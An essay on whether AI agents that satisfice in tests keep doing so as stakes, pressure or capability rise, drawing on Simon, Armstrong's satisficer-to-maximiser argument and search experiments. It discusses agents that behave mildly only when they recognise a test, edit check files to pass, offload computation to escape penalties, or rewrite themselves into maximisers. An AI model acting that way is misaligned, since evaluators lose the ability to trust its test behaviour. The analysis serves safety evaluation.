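# Does satisficing seen in tests persist when stakes, pressure or capability rise?

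## What satisficing is and what could change it

Satisficing means choosing an option that is good enough and stopping the search for a better one. The American social scientist Herbert Simon developed the idea in two papers, published in 1955 and 1956, as an alternative to the economic theory of his day, which assumed that people maximise by comparing all their options and picking the one with the highest value. Researchers in AI safety later applied the idea to artificial agents, because a system that stops at good enough looks safer than one that pursues a goal without limit and could do great damage for a last small improvement. But an AI system that stops at good enough in a test may have a real stopping point, or it may have lacked the reason, time or ability to go further in that test.

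### Simon's idea

Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) begins with what classical theory requires of a chooser. The chooser must know which outcomes each option could lead to, value and rank them all, and assign probabilities when the outcomes are uncertain. Simon saw no evidence that people do these computations in choices of any complexity. He proposed instead that the chooser has an aspiration level, a standard for which outcomes are good enough. The chooser looks at options one after another and takes the first that meets the standard.

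Simon's example is the sale of a house. The seller settles on $15,000 as an acceptable price. Offers arrive one at a time, and the seller has to answer each before seeing the next. A satisficer takes the first offer above $15,000, and counts both $16,000 and $25,000 as satisfactory. A maximiser also considers what later buyers might bid, and holds out whenever waiting has the higher expected value (the average of the possible results, weighted by probability). Simon showed in an appendix that the maximiser needs almost complete information about the probabilities of all later offers to do this properly, while the satisficer needs only an acceptable price and a willingness to revise it.

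The same contrast applies to an AI agent, meaning a system that carries out a task in many steps with tools such as a code editor. Suppose a company asks an agent to make a slow program run in under ten seconds. A satisficing agent tries a few changes, gets the program down to nine seconds and reports back. A maximising agent whose measure is speed keeps going. It rewrites the program in another language, takes over more servers, and stops only when it cannot make the program any faster.

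Simon's work contains two different reasons for stopping a search early, and both occur in chess. The first is that the player can't examine every option. By Simon's rough estimate, a sequence of sixteen moves in the middle of a game allows about 10^24 legal variations. Searching only for a clearly good position could cut the number to examine to fewer than 100. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes Simon's later remark that people satisfice "because they have not the wits to maximize". The second reason is that the player has nothing more to gain. A player who finds a forced checkmate generally plays it without checking whether another move also forces mate. More computing power would change the search in the first case, but it would give the player in the second no reason to look further.

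The aspiration level can change. Simon proposed, as what he called a vague principle, that it rises when a chooser finds satisfactory options easily and falls when they are hard to find. His Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), says that aspirations rise in a benign environment and fall in a harsh one. Simon's 1955 paper also notes that a chooser who finds nothing satisfactory can keep the same standard and consider more options. According to Simon, the more persistent the organism, the more it widens the search and the less it lowers its standard.

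In a recent model, whether an agent keeps its current choice can depend on whether that choice meets its standard. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, study a rule that scores each option by multiplying its share of past tries by its average reward minus the aspiration level. Suppose an agent has tried option A 80 times, with an average reward of 0.6, and option B 20 times, with an average of 0.5. If its aspiration level is 0.55, A scores 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 and B scores 0.2 × (−0.05) = −0.01, so the agent stays with A. With the same experience but an aspiration level of 0.7, A scores −0.08 and B scores −0.04, so the agent explores B, the option it knows less well. Steady behaviour from an agent that has met its standard is therefore poor evidence of what it will do when it falls short.

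### Three rules under one name

Writers on AI use "satisficing" for at least three rules. They agree in easy cases and come apart once outcomes are uncertain.

Under Simon's satisficing rule, the chooser examines options in some order and takes the first whose value reaches a level k. The search stops there, so later options play no part in the decision, and the order of search can matter as much as k.

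**Being content at a level of expected utility.** Utility measures how much an agent values an outcome. An agent can satisfice by accepting any plan whose expected utility is at least some threshold k. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1953), a draft of the 1955 paper, lists a rule of this form and a stricter one that requires every possible outcome to reach k. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) gives the example of an agent that makes paperclips and has a target of nine. It is content once it is 90% sure of having built ten, because 0.9 × 10 = 9.

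This rule sets a minimum but doesn't determine which of the plans that meet it the agent will take. *Mild optimization*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, uses the example of an AI asked to paint one car pink. If the agent accepts any plan with at least a 0.95 probability of a pink car, it could take a modest plan or one that reaches 0.99999999 by extreme means. The argument that satisficers tend to turn into maximisers starts from this freedom to choose, which some later designs are meant to limit. One of them is the quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction of a trusted distribution of actions.

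**Maximising a capped utility.** Here the agent does look for the best option, but its measure stops rising at some point. *Quantifying Bounded Rationality* (2025) formalises Simon's aspiration level in this way, with a function u(x) that equals 1 when x is above a reference point x₀ and 0 otherwise. Simon used a two-valued pay-off himself, and the difference lies in what the agent does with it. His chooser looks for an option whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory, and having found one has nothing left to improve. An agent that maximises the expected value of u seldom gets that far, because the expected value of u is just the probability that x exceeds x₀:

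E[u(x)] = P(x > x₀)

The pink-car agent prefers a 0.9999 chance that at least one car is pink to a 0.999 chance. In an uncertain world, there is nearly always some way to raise that probability a little. If turning all the matter within reach into pink cars would raise it slightly, the agent would prefer to do that.

A commenter on Armstrong's post described a gamble on which an agent with a threshold and an agent with a cap can choose differently. The agent can have nine paperclips for certain, or one chance in 10^100 of getting 10^101 paperclips. The gamble's expected number of paperclips is ten, so an agent that is content with an expected nine can accept it as readily as the certain nine. An agent that maximises E[min(paperclips, 9)] counts the jackpot as only nine, so it values the gamble at almost nothing and takes the certain nine. Armstrong's post at one point treats the two agents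 as the same, but in the comments Armstrong distinguishes them and agrees that the capped agent is already a maximiser.

A satisficer accepts any option that meets a set standard and does not look for the best one. A maximiser picks the option with the highest expected value by its own measure. Simon's rule and the expected-utility threshold both describe satisficers. The capped agent is a maximiser that holds back only while extra effort would not increase its certainty.

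### What can rise after a test

**Stakes** are how much more a better outcome is worth to the agent than a worse one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces an example from the statistician Leonard Savage, in which a person has to bet money on a remote digit of π. Strict theory requires the person to compute the digit, which would be wasteful if the computing cost more than the prize. Even a committed maximiser would do well to guess when the prize is small, but a large enough prize makes the computation worth doing, without any change in the person's skill or tastes.

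Worth here means worth to the agent. Telling a language model that a task carries a million-dollar bonus raises the stakes only if such bonuses matter for the model's own goals. If an agent's utility is capped, outcomes beyond the cap add nothing to it, however much other people value them.

**Pressure** can mean two things that are easy to confuse. One is optimisation pressure, which is how strongly training, sampling or search selects for a high score. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) defines it exactly for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a numerical reward. In one of the paper's two versions, the agent takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/α). Q is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then acts as well as possible, and α controls how random its choices are. The optimisation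 pressure is λ = e^(−α), which is close to 0 when the agent acts almost at random and close to 1 when it nearly always takes the action with the highest Q.

For example, an agent choosing between actions worth 1.0 and 0.9 takes the better one 52.5% of the time at α = 1 (λ ≈ 0.37) and more than 99.99% of the time at α = 0.01 (λ ≈ 0.99). The values of the actions are the same at both settings, but someone who watched the agent only at α = 1 might conclude that it found both actions good enough. A company can also apply optimisation pressure to a model's output without altering the model, by drawing a hundred answers and keeping the one with the highest score.

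Situational pressure is what the agent faces during a task, such as deadlines, threats, scarcity, failures and rivals. Suppose the agent with the slow program has an hour left, has failed three times and has been warned that another system will replace it. Without any retraining, it might react mildly, by lowering its standard and handing in a program that runs in twelve seconds. It might instead keep the ten-second standard and start considering options it had previously ignored, including some that its instructions forbid. Simon's account of aspiration levels allows for both reactions.

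**Capability** is how well a system can find and carry out plans, whatever its inclination to do so. Evaluators need to measure capability and inclination separately. If an agent does not choose an extreme plan, an evaluator can ask it directly to produce one in a harmless setting. If it fails, it may not have chosen the plan earlier because it could not find it. Greater capability can also raise an agent's standard for what is good enough, because it makes satisfactory options easier to find, and on Simon's principle easy search raises the aspiration level. That gives some reason to expect change even in a genuine satisficer, although Simon was describing organisms, and a trained model may not adjust its standards in the same way.

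Satisficing seen in an ordinary test occurs with lower stakes, less pressure, fewer attempts and a less capable agent than may come later. The agent usually has nothing to gain or lose from the result, beyond whatever value its training has taught it to place on a good score. The task is short and solvable, so the agent seldom fails repeatedly or runs seriously short of time. Evaluators often look at one attempt or a handful, while a search for the highest score might run through thousands. They also test a particular version of the model with a particular set of tools, and its successors will be able to do more. Some evaluators build tests that deliberately raise one of these conditions.

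### Proxies and reward hacking

Tests and training both depend on proxies, which are measurable scores that stand in for what the designers want but can diverge from it. Reward hacking means raising the proxy in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Karwowski and colleagues use the example of an exam. Marks normally go along with knowledge of the subject, but a student with a strong enough incentive may cheat, which raises the mark without increasing the student's knowledge.

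Satisficers and maximisers can both hack rewards, so reward hacking does not show which one an agent is. A student who needs 50% to pass an exam, copies just enough answers to get there and then stops has both cheated and satisficed. Copying happened to be the first acceptable option. A student who wants the highest possible mark may still be honest, because the invigilator is watching or because honest work earns more marks. To tell a satisficer from a maximiser, an observer has to know whether the agent stops once it has reached its standard.

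### The question

How much of an agent's mild behaviour in tests should we expect to remain if the stakes, one of the two kinds of pressure, or the agent's capability rises while the rest stay fixed?

Keeping the other factors fixed is hard. A new model is often more capable than the last and has also had more training against a score, so either could explain a difference between the two. A task with higher stakes may also be harder, so the agent may also face failure or run short of time. Separating stakes, pressure and capability is still useful because the answer may differ for each. An agent with a firm stopping point could ignore a larger reward but break a rule when a deadline might leave it short of its standard. An agent that is mild only because it cannot find the extreme plan could behave the same under every deadline but quite differently in a more capable version.

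## What a good-enough choice reveals when the search is hidden

An evaluator usually sees what an agent submits but much less of how the agent produced it. In the earlier example, an agent asked to make a slow program run in under ten seconds submits a version that takes nine and reports that it has finished. At least five kinds of agent could have done this, and they would behave differently if the stakes, the pressure or their capability rose.

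### Five agents with the same result

A true satisficer stops because nine seconds meets its standard, and it would stop there even if a faster version were easy to find.

A maximiser seeks the fastest program it can get, but when each further attempt uses up time or computing power that it also values, it stops once it expects the next attempt to use up more value than it would add.

A weak maximiser would keep improving this program if it could, but it can't find a way to make it any faster.

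A maximiser can also stop because it already has the highest possible score. If the test gives full marks to every program that runs in under ten seconds, an agent that wants the highest mark gains nothing by speeding up a program that runs in nine.

Finally, an agent may behave mildly because it recognises signs of a test and does what it expects the evaluators to approve of. In ordinary use, the same agent would take over more servers to speed up the program.

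| Agent | If stakes rise | If situational pressure rises | If capability rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| True satisficer | Keeps its standard | Keeps its standard while it can still meet it | Meets the same standard sooner |
| Maximiser that pays to search | Searches longer and accepts only better results | Stops earlier if searching costs more, later if a poor result costs more | Searches for better results, because each attempt costs less |
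| Maximiser too weak to find better | Tries harder, with little improvement | Tries harder, with little improvement | Takes the better option once it can find it |
| Maximiser at its ceiling | Changes nothing until a higher score is possible | Changes nothing while full marks are safe | Changes nothing, unless it finds a way to lift the ceiling |
| Agent that recognises a test | Stays mild while it believes it is in a test | Stays mild while it believes it is in a test | Recognises more tests, so its mildness there tells evaluators less |

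The table leaves out optimisation pressure, which can act on the output alone or change the agent itself. If a company keeps only the fastest of many programs written by a true satisficer, it gets a faster program than the agent usually writes, but the agent stays the same. Training the agent on speed may replace its ten-second standard with something else.

Raising the stakes can expose a maximiser that limits its search to save effort. It is much less useful for distinguishing a true satisficer from a maximiser that is too weak to do better or has reached its ceiling, since all three may produce the same program as before. An evaluator therefore needs to change more than one condition. One agent can also fit two of these descriptions at once.

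### What final choices leave open

The economists Aguiar, Boccardi and Dean (2015) point out in *Satisficing and Stochastic Choice* that a record of what people chose from different sets of options cannot separate satisficing from maximising. In their example, a traveller wants a book for a flight that is funny, well reviewed and long enough to last the journey, and buys the first one that qualifies. An observer who sees only the purchase can always suppose that every book in the shop was good enough and that the traveller happened to pick up this one first. Aguiar and colleagues prove that this kind of explanation fits any pattern of choices, including how often a person picks each option over many repetitions, unless the observer assumes something about the order of search.

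One helpful assumption is that every option has some chance of being considered first. A satisficer will then sometimes choose each available option that meets its standard, and will never choose an option below the standard over a satisfactory one. Suppose an evaluator gives an AI agent the same faulty program many times, with three possible repairs. The agent picks repair A in three-eighths of the runs, repair B in five-eighths and repair C in none. If the agent is a satisficer, A and B meet its standard and C does not.

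But an agent that compares all three repairs every time, ranks A and B joint first and picks between them at random would produce the same frequencies. Aguiar and colleagues show that their satisficing model is equivalent to a model of such an agent, which considers every option and is indifferent only among the best ones. If A and B both earn full marks, a maximiser has no reason to prefer either, and repeating the same test will never distinguish it from a satisficer.

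A very strict standard causes the opposite confusion, making a satisficer look like a maximiser. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, study an agent that chooses repeatedly among options, each of which yields 1 or 0 with a probability the agent doesn't know. If the best option yields 1 in 60% of tries and the second best in 50%, an aspiration level of 0.55 leaves only one satisfactory option. They prove that their satisficing rule settles on a satisfactory option after enough tries. Here that is the best option, even though the agent was only looking for one above 0.55.

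A record of the search rules out more explanations than the final choice alone. Dean's (2017) lecture slides, *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data*, list two predictions that such a record can test. A satisficer should choose the last item it looked at, unless it has looked at everything, and it should be less likely to keep searching the better its best find so far. The logs of AI agents often contain such a record, because they list which files the agent opened and which versions it tried. If an agent tries six versions of a program, has more ideas left and hands in the third version, it has not followed Simon's rule. But a maximiser that loses a fixed amount of utility for each item it looks at also passes both tests.

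### The search-cost model

*Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, a post on an AI safety forum, explains why with an imaginary slot machine. For a fixed price, the machine prints a ticket with a random number between 0 and 1, each equally likely. The player can buy as many tickets as they like but can cash in only the highest. The post likens this player to an agent that spends computing power to generate and compare plans.

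Let c be the price of a ticket and S the stake, meaning the value of a perfect ticket. If the player's best ticket so far is x, the next one beats it with probability 1 − x. When it does, it beats it by (1 − x)/2 on average. The expected gain from one more ticket is therefore S(1 − x)²/2, and buying it is worthwhile only while this exceeds c. The player should stop at the first ticket that reaches

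r = 1 − √(2c/S)

Economists call r the reservation value. If a ticket costs more than half the stake, the player should not buy any.

With a price of 0.02 and a stake of 1, the reservation value is 1 − √0.04 = 0.8. The player buys tickets until one shows at least 0.8, which takes five tickets on average, and then stops. A satisficer with a fixed standard of 0.8 does exactly the same, ticket for ticket. They separate when the conditions change:

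| Stake S | Price c | Maximiser stops at | Tickets it buys on average | Fixed-standard satisficer stops at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 50 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.98 | 50 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 0.0002 | 0.998 | 500 | 0.8 |

The two middle rows give the same stopping point because only the ratio c/S matters. Multiplying the stakes by 100 has the same effect as dividing the search cost by 100. A more capable agent has a lower cost per look, so capability acts through the same ratio as the stakes. *Search and Satisficing*, a 2011 economics paper, includes ability explicitly in its model. Studying an option for one period reveals its value with probability q, and the reservation value depends on the cost of a period divided by q. An agent that is twice as likely to work out an option's value in one period therefore behaves as if searching cost half as much.

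For an agent of this kind, releasing a more capable version has the same effect as raising the stakes, even if the tasks stay the same. An evaluator could therefore learn something about future versions by raising the stakes for the present one, provided that the agent really values what is at stake. The increase would have to be large, because doubling the stake moves the reservation value only from 0.8 to about 0.86, which an evaluator could easily miss in a small number of runs.

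Pressure can raise or lower the point at which an agent stops searching. If a deadline leaves only a one-in-two chance that another ticket will count, each ticket effectively costs twice as much, and the reservation value falls from 0.8 to about 0.72. If a threat makes a poor result much worse for the agent than a good one, the higher stake raises the reservation value. An agent that settles for less under a deadline may therefore still be a maximiser.

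Greater capability can also raise a satisficer's results by bringing new options within reach. Suppose a more capable agent draws from values between 0 and 2 instead of 0 and 1. A satisficer with a standard of 0.8 still takes the first option that reaches it, but the options it accepts now average 1.4 instead of 0.9. An evaluator who looked only at average results could mistake this for maximising, although the maximiser with a stake of 1 that loses 0.02 with each draw would accept nothing below about 1.72.

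A maximiser that behaves mildly because computation counts against it does so only while that penalty applies. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* considers an agent that finds a way to hand its thinking over to another machine, so that the computation no longer counts against it. The agent then loses its reason to stop early, and according to the post, the switch to full maximising could be sudden.

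### An experiment that recorded the search

Searching takes people time and effort too, and researchers can use experiments to look for the rule people follow when they stop. In *Search and Satisficing*, Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011) found that most of their participants looked at options one after another and stopped once they found one that was good enough.

Undergraduates at New York University chose among amounts of money, each written in words as a sum with three or seven additions and subtractions. Each screen showed 10, 20 or 40 sums. The amounts averaged about $4 and went up to $35, and the students received what they had chosen in two randomly drawn rounds. In the ordinary version of the task, 22 students made 657 choices without a time limit. They missed the best option in almost 38% of rounds, and in 65% of the rounds with 40 of the longer sums.

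Those final choices could have come from students who stopped early or from students who checked every sum and made mistakes. To tell these apart, Caplin and colleagues ran another version in which 76 students had up to two minutes per round and could change their selection at any time. Only the selection at a randomly chosen moment counted, and the students learned which moment only afterwards. This gave them a reason to select each better option as soon as they found it, so their clicks recorded the progress of the search.

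Of the 76 students, 68 moved from lower to higher amounts much more consistently than random clicking would produce. For these students, the researchers estimated a reservation value for each type of screen:

| Options on the screen | Short sums | Long sums |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $9.54 | $6.36 |
| 20 | $11.18 | $9.95 |
| 40 | $15.54 | $10.84 |

The rule "continue below this amount, stop above it" matched about 86% of the students' decisions with short sums and 78% with long ones, compared with 50% for stopping at random. A rule of stopping after a set time did not fit, because students who found a large amount straight away stopped quickly. Arithmetic mistakes did not fully explain the results either. In the rounds with 40 long sums, simulated students who examined every option but misjudged its value missed the best option 44% of the time, while the real students missed it 81% of the time.

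The students settled for less when searching was harder. With ten options on the screen, they stopped at about $6 when the sums were long but held out for more than $9 when the sums were short. The search-cost model predicts this result, which also fits Simon's principle that standards rise when satisfactory options are easy to find.

In other respects the students did not behave like ideal maximisers. Their reservation values were higher when the screen showed more options. In the model, the number of options should make no difference, because it does not change what one more look is worth. Caplin and colleagues also found no sign that the students lowered their reservation values during a round in the version with the random moment. A maximiser would have done so, because a further look became less likely to count as time passed. The researchers suggest that the students may have used a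 rule of thumb from everyday life, where looking further in a large selection also teaches people what is available.

Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked people's eye movements while they chose under time pressure, and also found a stopping rule that combined features of optimal search and satisficing. The distinction between a true satisficer and a maximiser that accounts for the time and effort of searching may therefore be too sharp for people. Their standards respond to their surroundings, but less precisely than the formula for optimal search requires.

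### An experiment that raised the stakes a hundredfold

*Search and Satisficing* changed the difficulty of the task but not the size of the prizes. *Cognitive Biases* (Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, 2023) raised the prizes by a factor of 100. Its participants were 1,236 students in Nairobi, where the researchers could afford bonuses that were large relative to local incomes. Each student first answered two questions for a flat fee and then two of a different type for a possible bonus. In some sessions, chosen at random, the bonus was 130 Kenyan shillings, or about $1.30. In the others it was 13,000 shillings, slightly more than the median participant's monthly income.

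The questions came from research on common errors of reasoning. In one, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 shillings more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 shillings, but the correct answer is 5. In other questions, the student had to estimate how likely a woman with a positive mammogram is to have cancer, choose which cards to turn over to check a rule, or estimate a quantity after seeing an irrelevant number.

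The larger bonus made the students take 39% longer over their answers but barely improved them. On the bat-and-ball type of question, the share of correct answers rose from 38% to about 48%. No other task showed a statistically significant improvement, and for the abstract versions of the mammogram and card problems, the data rule out gains of more than about 4 percentage points. A group of 68 researchers and Harvard students had expected performance to improve by about 25% when the bonus went from standard to very high.

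Enke and colleagues think the students mostly lacked the right way of looking at the problem, not the willingness to work on it. An extra minute spent on a question was associated with only about one percentage point more correct answers. The bat-and-ball question, the exception, fits this explanation because it mainly requires people to distrust their first answer, which they can easily check. The researchers also mention overconfidence, since students who were already sure of a wrong answer had little reason to reconsider it, however large the bonus.

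The students' response times suggest that they worked harder when there was more to win, but an evaluator who saw only their answers might have concluded that stakes hardly affect people. Most of the students resembled the maximiser that is too weak to find anything better, at least in that extra effort helped them little. If they had learned how to solve such problems, the larger bonus might have mattered much more.

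The experiment also shows a limit of the search-cost model. Higher stakes can substitute for higher capability only if more searching eventually finds something better. A student who doesn't know how to combine a test result with the rarity of a disease can think about the mammogram problem for an hour and still get it wrong.

### From students to AI systems

The method of these experiments applies to AI systems better than their numerical findings do. Evaluators can change one condition at a time, such as the stake or the computing budget, and measure effort as well as results. AI agents are in some ways easier to study than students, because an evaluator can start the same model from the same point hundreds of times and read the log of its attempts. The length of the model's written reasoning can serve as a rough counterpart to response time, although the model may also do work that does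 not appear in the text.

The stakes are harder to reproduce with a language model, which can't spend a bonus as the students in Nairobi could. If a model behaves the same when the stated bonus grows, it may have a firm standard, or the bonus may not work as an incentive. Enke and colleagues checked whether their students took the bonus seriously. Two-thirds later remembered the exact amount, and the longer response times suggested that they believed in it. A model's recall of the amount proves very little, so an evaluator would need to find a reward that demonstrably changes its behaviour in another task before concluding that it ignores higher stakes in this one.

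The cost of searching also differs. For the students, it was time and tedious arithmetic, whereas a developer can build a cost into an AI system. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* gives the example of adaptive computation time, a training method by Alex Graves that penalises a neural network for computing longer. Another model may have learned to stop after a typical number of steps regardless of cost, so the formula for the reservation value would not predict what it does when the stakes rise. Where searching has a real cost, that cost can fall much faster for a machine than for a person, because a company can move a model to cheaper hardware but a student cannot become a hundred times faster at arithmetic.

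Tests of AI systems have a further problem if the systems can recognise them, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a human baseline scored 0.92, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The study measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they notice one unprompted or behave differently because of it. Still, an agent with this ability could look like a satisficer at every stake an evaluator tries. Very high stakes might even make a test easier to recognise, because real users seldom tell a model that millions of dollars depend on one small program.

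### Why cheating does not reveal a maximiser

Reward hacking does not show whether an agent is a satisficer or a maximiser either, because satisficers can cheat too, for instance when cheating is the easiest way to meet their standard. Suppose an agent has to make a program pass a set of automated checks. Repairing the program takes forty steps, but editing the file that contains the checks takes two. A satisficer that considers the shortest options first will find the edit first, and if its only standard is that the checks pass, it will stop there. A maximiser whose goal is to make the program work as well as possible would repair the program.

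A satisficer can also cheat because it hasn't met its standard. In the model of Aguiar and colleagues, a satisficer that finds nothing good enough searches every option and takes the best, as a maximiser would. If the honest repair passes 95 of 100 checks and the agent's standard is all 100, the agent keeps searching. If that standard doesn't require honesty, the agent will eventually consider editing the file. Until it meets its standard, its persistence looks the same as a maximiser's.

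This makes it hard to interpret an exploit rate that rises when tasks get harder. The honest route may no longer meet a satisficer's standard, it may now take too much searching for a maximiser that weighs search effort against reward, or a weak agent may be unable to find it. The same ambiguity affects purpose-built tests, such as the Reward Hacking Benchmark, and evaluations of new models, such as the one of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an organisation that tests AI agents.

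An evaluator could test whether an agent stops once it has passed by setting the pass mark at 100 points and leaving open an exploit that yields up to 1,000 points for a little more work. A satisficer whose standard is the pass mark would have no reason to continue past 100 points, while a score maximiser would go on to 1,000 if the extra points were worth the work to it. The evaluator would have to repeat the test with the exploits in a different order, since a satisficer might find the 1,000-point exploit first and take it simply because it passes.

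## Arguments that a satisficer becomes a maximiser or builds one

An agent that can write software may also be able to change its own decision rule. A true satisficer could then pass every test of whether it stops once it meets its standard, and later turn itself into a maximiser. It could also remain a satisficer and write a separate program that maximises. In both cases, its mild behaviour in the test would be poor evidence of what happens afterwards.

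The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that becoming a maximiser is an easy way for a satisficer to reach its target. The argument has a gap, but it holds in some situations.

### Armstrong's inequality

Armstrong's satisficer is the kind with a threshold for expected utility. Call its utility function U, and imagine two worlds that differ only in one agent, A, which has the same knowledge and skill in both. In one world A maximises U, and in the other it satisfices. Then

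E(U, if A is a maximiser) ≥ E(U, if A is a satisficer)

because wherever the two would choose differently, the maximiser's choice has the higher expected utility. Armstrong allows an exception for worlds in which other agents punish A simply for being a maximiser.

A satisficer that has found a complicated strategy that would reach its threshold can either carry it out or turn itself into a maximiser. By the inequality, the maximiser will do at least as well. The rewrite might also be simple. If the agent's code goes through possible plans and stops at the first one above the threshold, changing a few lines could make it check every plan and return the best. Armstrong concluded that unless designers ban every variant of this move, people should assume that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers.

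But the inequality only shows that the agent would do no worse after the rewrite. A maximiser has to take the better of two plans, whereas a satisficer has no reason to prefer it when both reach the threshold. Armstrong's later post *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017) puts this formally. Let g(x) equal 1 when x is at least the threshold c, and 0 otherwise. The satisficer wants g(E(U)) to be as high as possible. If plan p has a higher expected utility than plan q, then

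g(E(U|p)) ≥ g(E(U|q))

With a threshold of c = 9, for example, plans worth 12 and 10 both score 1, so the satisficer may take either. Its rule permits it to become a maximiser but requires this only when every alternative falls short of the threshold.

A commenter on Armstrong's 2011 post asked why a satisficer that expected to do well enough would not stay as it was. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximiser meets the requirement, and that an agent content to remain a satisficer forever would never get anything done. His reply shows that the agent has to act, but not that it has to rewrite itself. Under Simon's rule, an agent that thinks of ordinary plans before it thinks of rewriting itself will take an ordinary plan if one is good enough.

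### A game show where a satisficer misses its target

Another commenter, BruceyB, described a case in which a satisficer does have a reason to change. Sally, whose target is nine paperclips, appears on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and she gets ten if she turns them down.

Before the toss, Sally considers what she would do after winning. As a satisficer she would accept the nine paperclips, because they meet her target. Her expected total is therefore

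½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5

which is less than nine. A maximiser would hold out for the ten paperclips, so its expected total is ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9. Sally reaches her target if she becomes a maximiser before the toss, and misses it if she stays as she is.

If her target drops to 8.5, she still accepts the nine paperclips after winning and still expects 8.5, which is now enough. Her rule allows her to become a maximiser, which would raise her expected total to nine, but she no longer needs to.

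| Sally's target | Expected total if she stays a satisficer | Expected total if she becomes a maximiser | Does she need to change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8.5 | 9 | No |
| 8.5 | 8.5 | 9 | No |
| 9 | 8.5 | 9 | Yes |
| 9.5 | 9 | 9 | No, because it makes no difference |

With a target of 9.5, Sally turns down the nine paperclips without rewriting herself, since they no longer satisfy her. She already makes the same choices as a maximiser, and neither can expect 9.5. A higher target therefore gives her a reason to rewrite herself only if it is above 8.5 and at most 9.

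In general, let k be the target, s the utility an agent expects if it stays a satisficer, m the utility it expects after becoming a maximiser, and d the cost of the change. The agent needs to do something different, and becoming a maximiser would be enough, when

s < k ≤ m − d

Even then, a smaller change may work. Sally would also expect nine paperclips if she raised her target to ten or committed to refusing the first prize. Becoming a maximiser has the advantage of also covering choices she has not foreseen.

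Stakes, pressure and capability affect this condition differently. If the show raises the stakes by replacing the ten paperclips with 1,000, a maximiser expects 504. Sally still expects 8.5 as a satisficer, so if her target is 8.5, she has no more need to change than before. Harsher conditions can create a need to change. If the prize for losing the toss drops from eight paperclips to seven, Sally expects only 8 as a satisficer but 8.5 as a maximiser, so she can't keep that target without changing. She could instead lower the target, as Simon thought choosers do when satisfactory options are hard to find.

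Greater skill at self-modification reduces d, the number of paperclips Sally loses by changing. If she lost a quarter of a paperclip, she would end up with 8.75 and miss a target of nine, as she would if she stayed a satisficer. If she lost nothing, she could reach the target by changing. Other kinds of capability can remove the need to change by increasing s, the number she gets as a satisficer. For example, if she could make sure of winning the toss, she would get nine paperclips without changing.

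An agent that commits to a whole strategy at the start does not have to rewrite itself, because it can adopt the strategy of refusing nine paperclips and taking ten. Armstrong inferred that such a satisficer would already behave like a maximiser in many situations. A commenter replied that the two still differ whenever several strategies reach the target, as when Sally's target is 8.5. Armstrong also suggested that a satisficer unsure it could work out the right strategy in advance might become a maximiser as a precaution. That seems most plausible for long tasks with many unforeseen choices.

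A related argument does not involve self-modification. Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, sets out the claim that a series of trades can leave an agent with a guaranteed loss if it does not maximise expected utility. On this argument, sophisticated systems are likely to be maximisers because they are unlikely to be so easy to exploit. A satisficer with a standard of nine paperclips does seem open to such trades. If it has twelve, it might trade them for eleven, then ten, then nine. But it would refuse to go below nine, so it would still meet its standard. This does not settle whether it would survive in competition with agents that keep their surplus.

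### Capping the expectation or the outcome

The argument that a satisficer would modify itself into a maximiser depends on where the designer puts the limit. If X is the number of paperclips, one agent can aim for a high value of min(E[X], 9), which caps the expected number. Another can aim for a high value of E[min(X, 9)], which caps the value of each outcome before averaging.

Of the two agents, only the one that caps its expectation would accept the earlier gamble, a 1 in 10^100 chance of 10^101 paperclips, over a certain nine. An ordinary paperclip maximiser would also take the gamble, so it would be a terrible replacement for the agent that caps each outcome. That agent therefore has a good reason not to become an unlimited maximiser or let one make its decisions. Armstrong's argument is about the agent that caps its expectation, which has no such reason.

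Suppose a satisficer can have 20 paperclips for certain, or a 90% chance of an astronomically large number and a 10% chance of none. One commenter thought it would prefer the certain 20, because the gamble might leave it unsatisfied later. Armstrong answered that both options put expected utility above the threshold now, and that nothing in the satisficing rule makes the agent care about staying satisfied. Adding that requirement creates a different problem. Expected utility depends on what the agent knows, so the agent could keep it above the threshold by blinding itself or switching itself off so that no bad news could reach it.

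Another commenter objected that Armstrong had made the result inevitable by leaving satisfaction out of the utility function. They compared such a satisficer to an honest man who wants as much money as possible and obeys the law only because it applies to him, although he can switch it off. If the agent valued satisfaction, it would be indifferent between staying a satisficer and becoming a maximiser. Armstrong replied that this would just be the capped maximiser again, and thought the remaining disagreement was about words. The choice of design still matters, because the two agents can do harm in different ways.

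A capped maximiser may use any amount of resources to become slightly more certain that it has succeeded. Suppose it has a 90% chance of having made nine paperclips and a 10% chance of having made none, so its expected utility is 8.1. Each check of its work halves the chance of failure. The first check adds 0.45 to its expected utility and the second adds 0.225. Every later check also adds something, though the total gain can never exceed 0.9. Suppose also that each check takes ten times the resources of the one before. The twentieth then takes 10^19 times as much as the first and adds less than a millionth of a paperclip. If the agent's utility function doesn't penalise using resources, it will still prefer making the twentieth check, and the one after it, to stopping.

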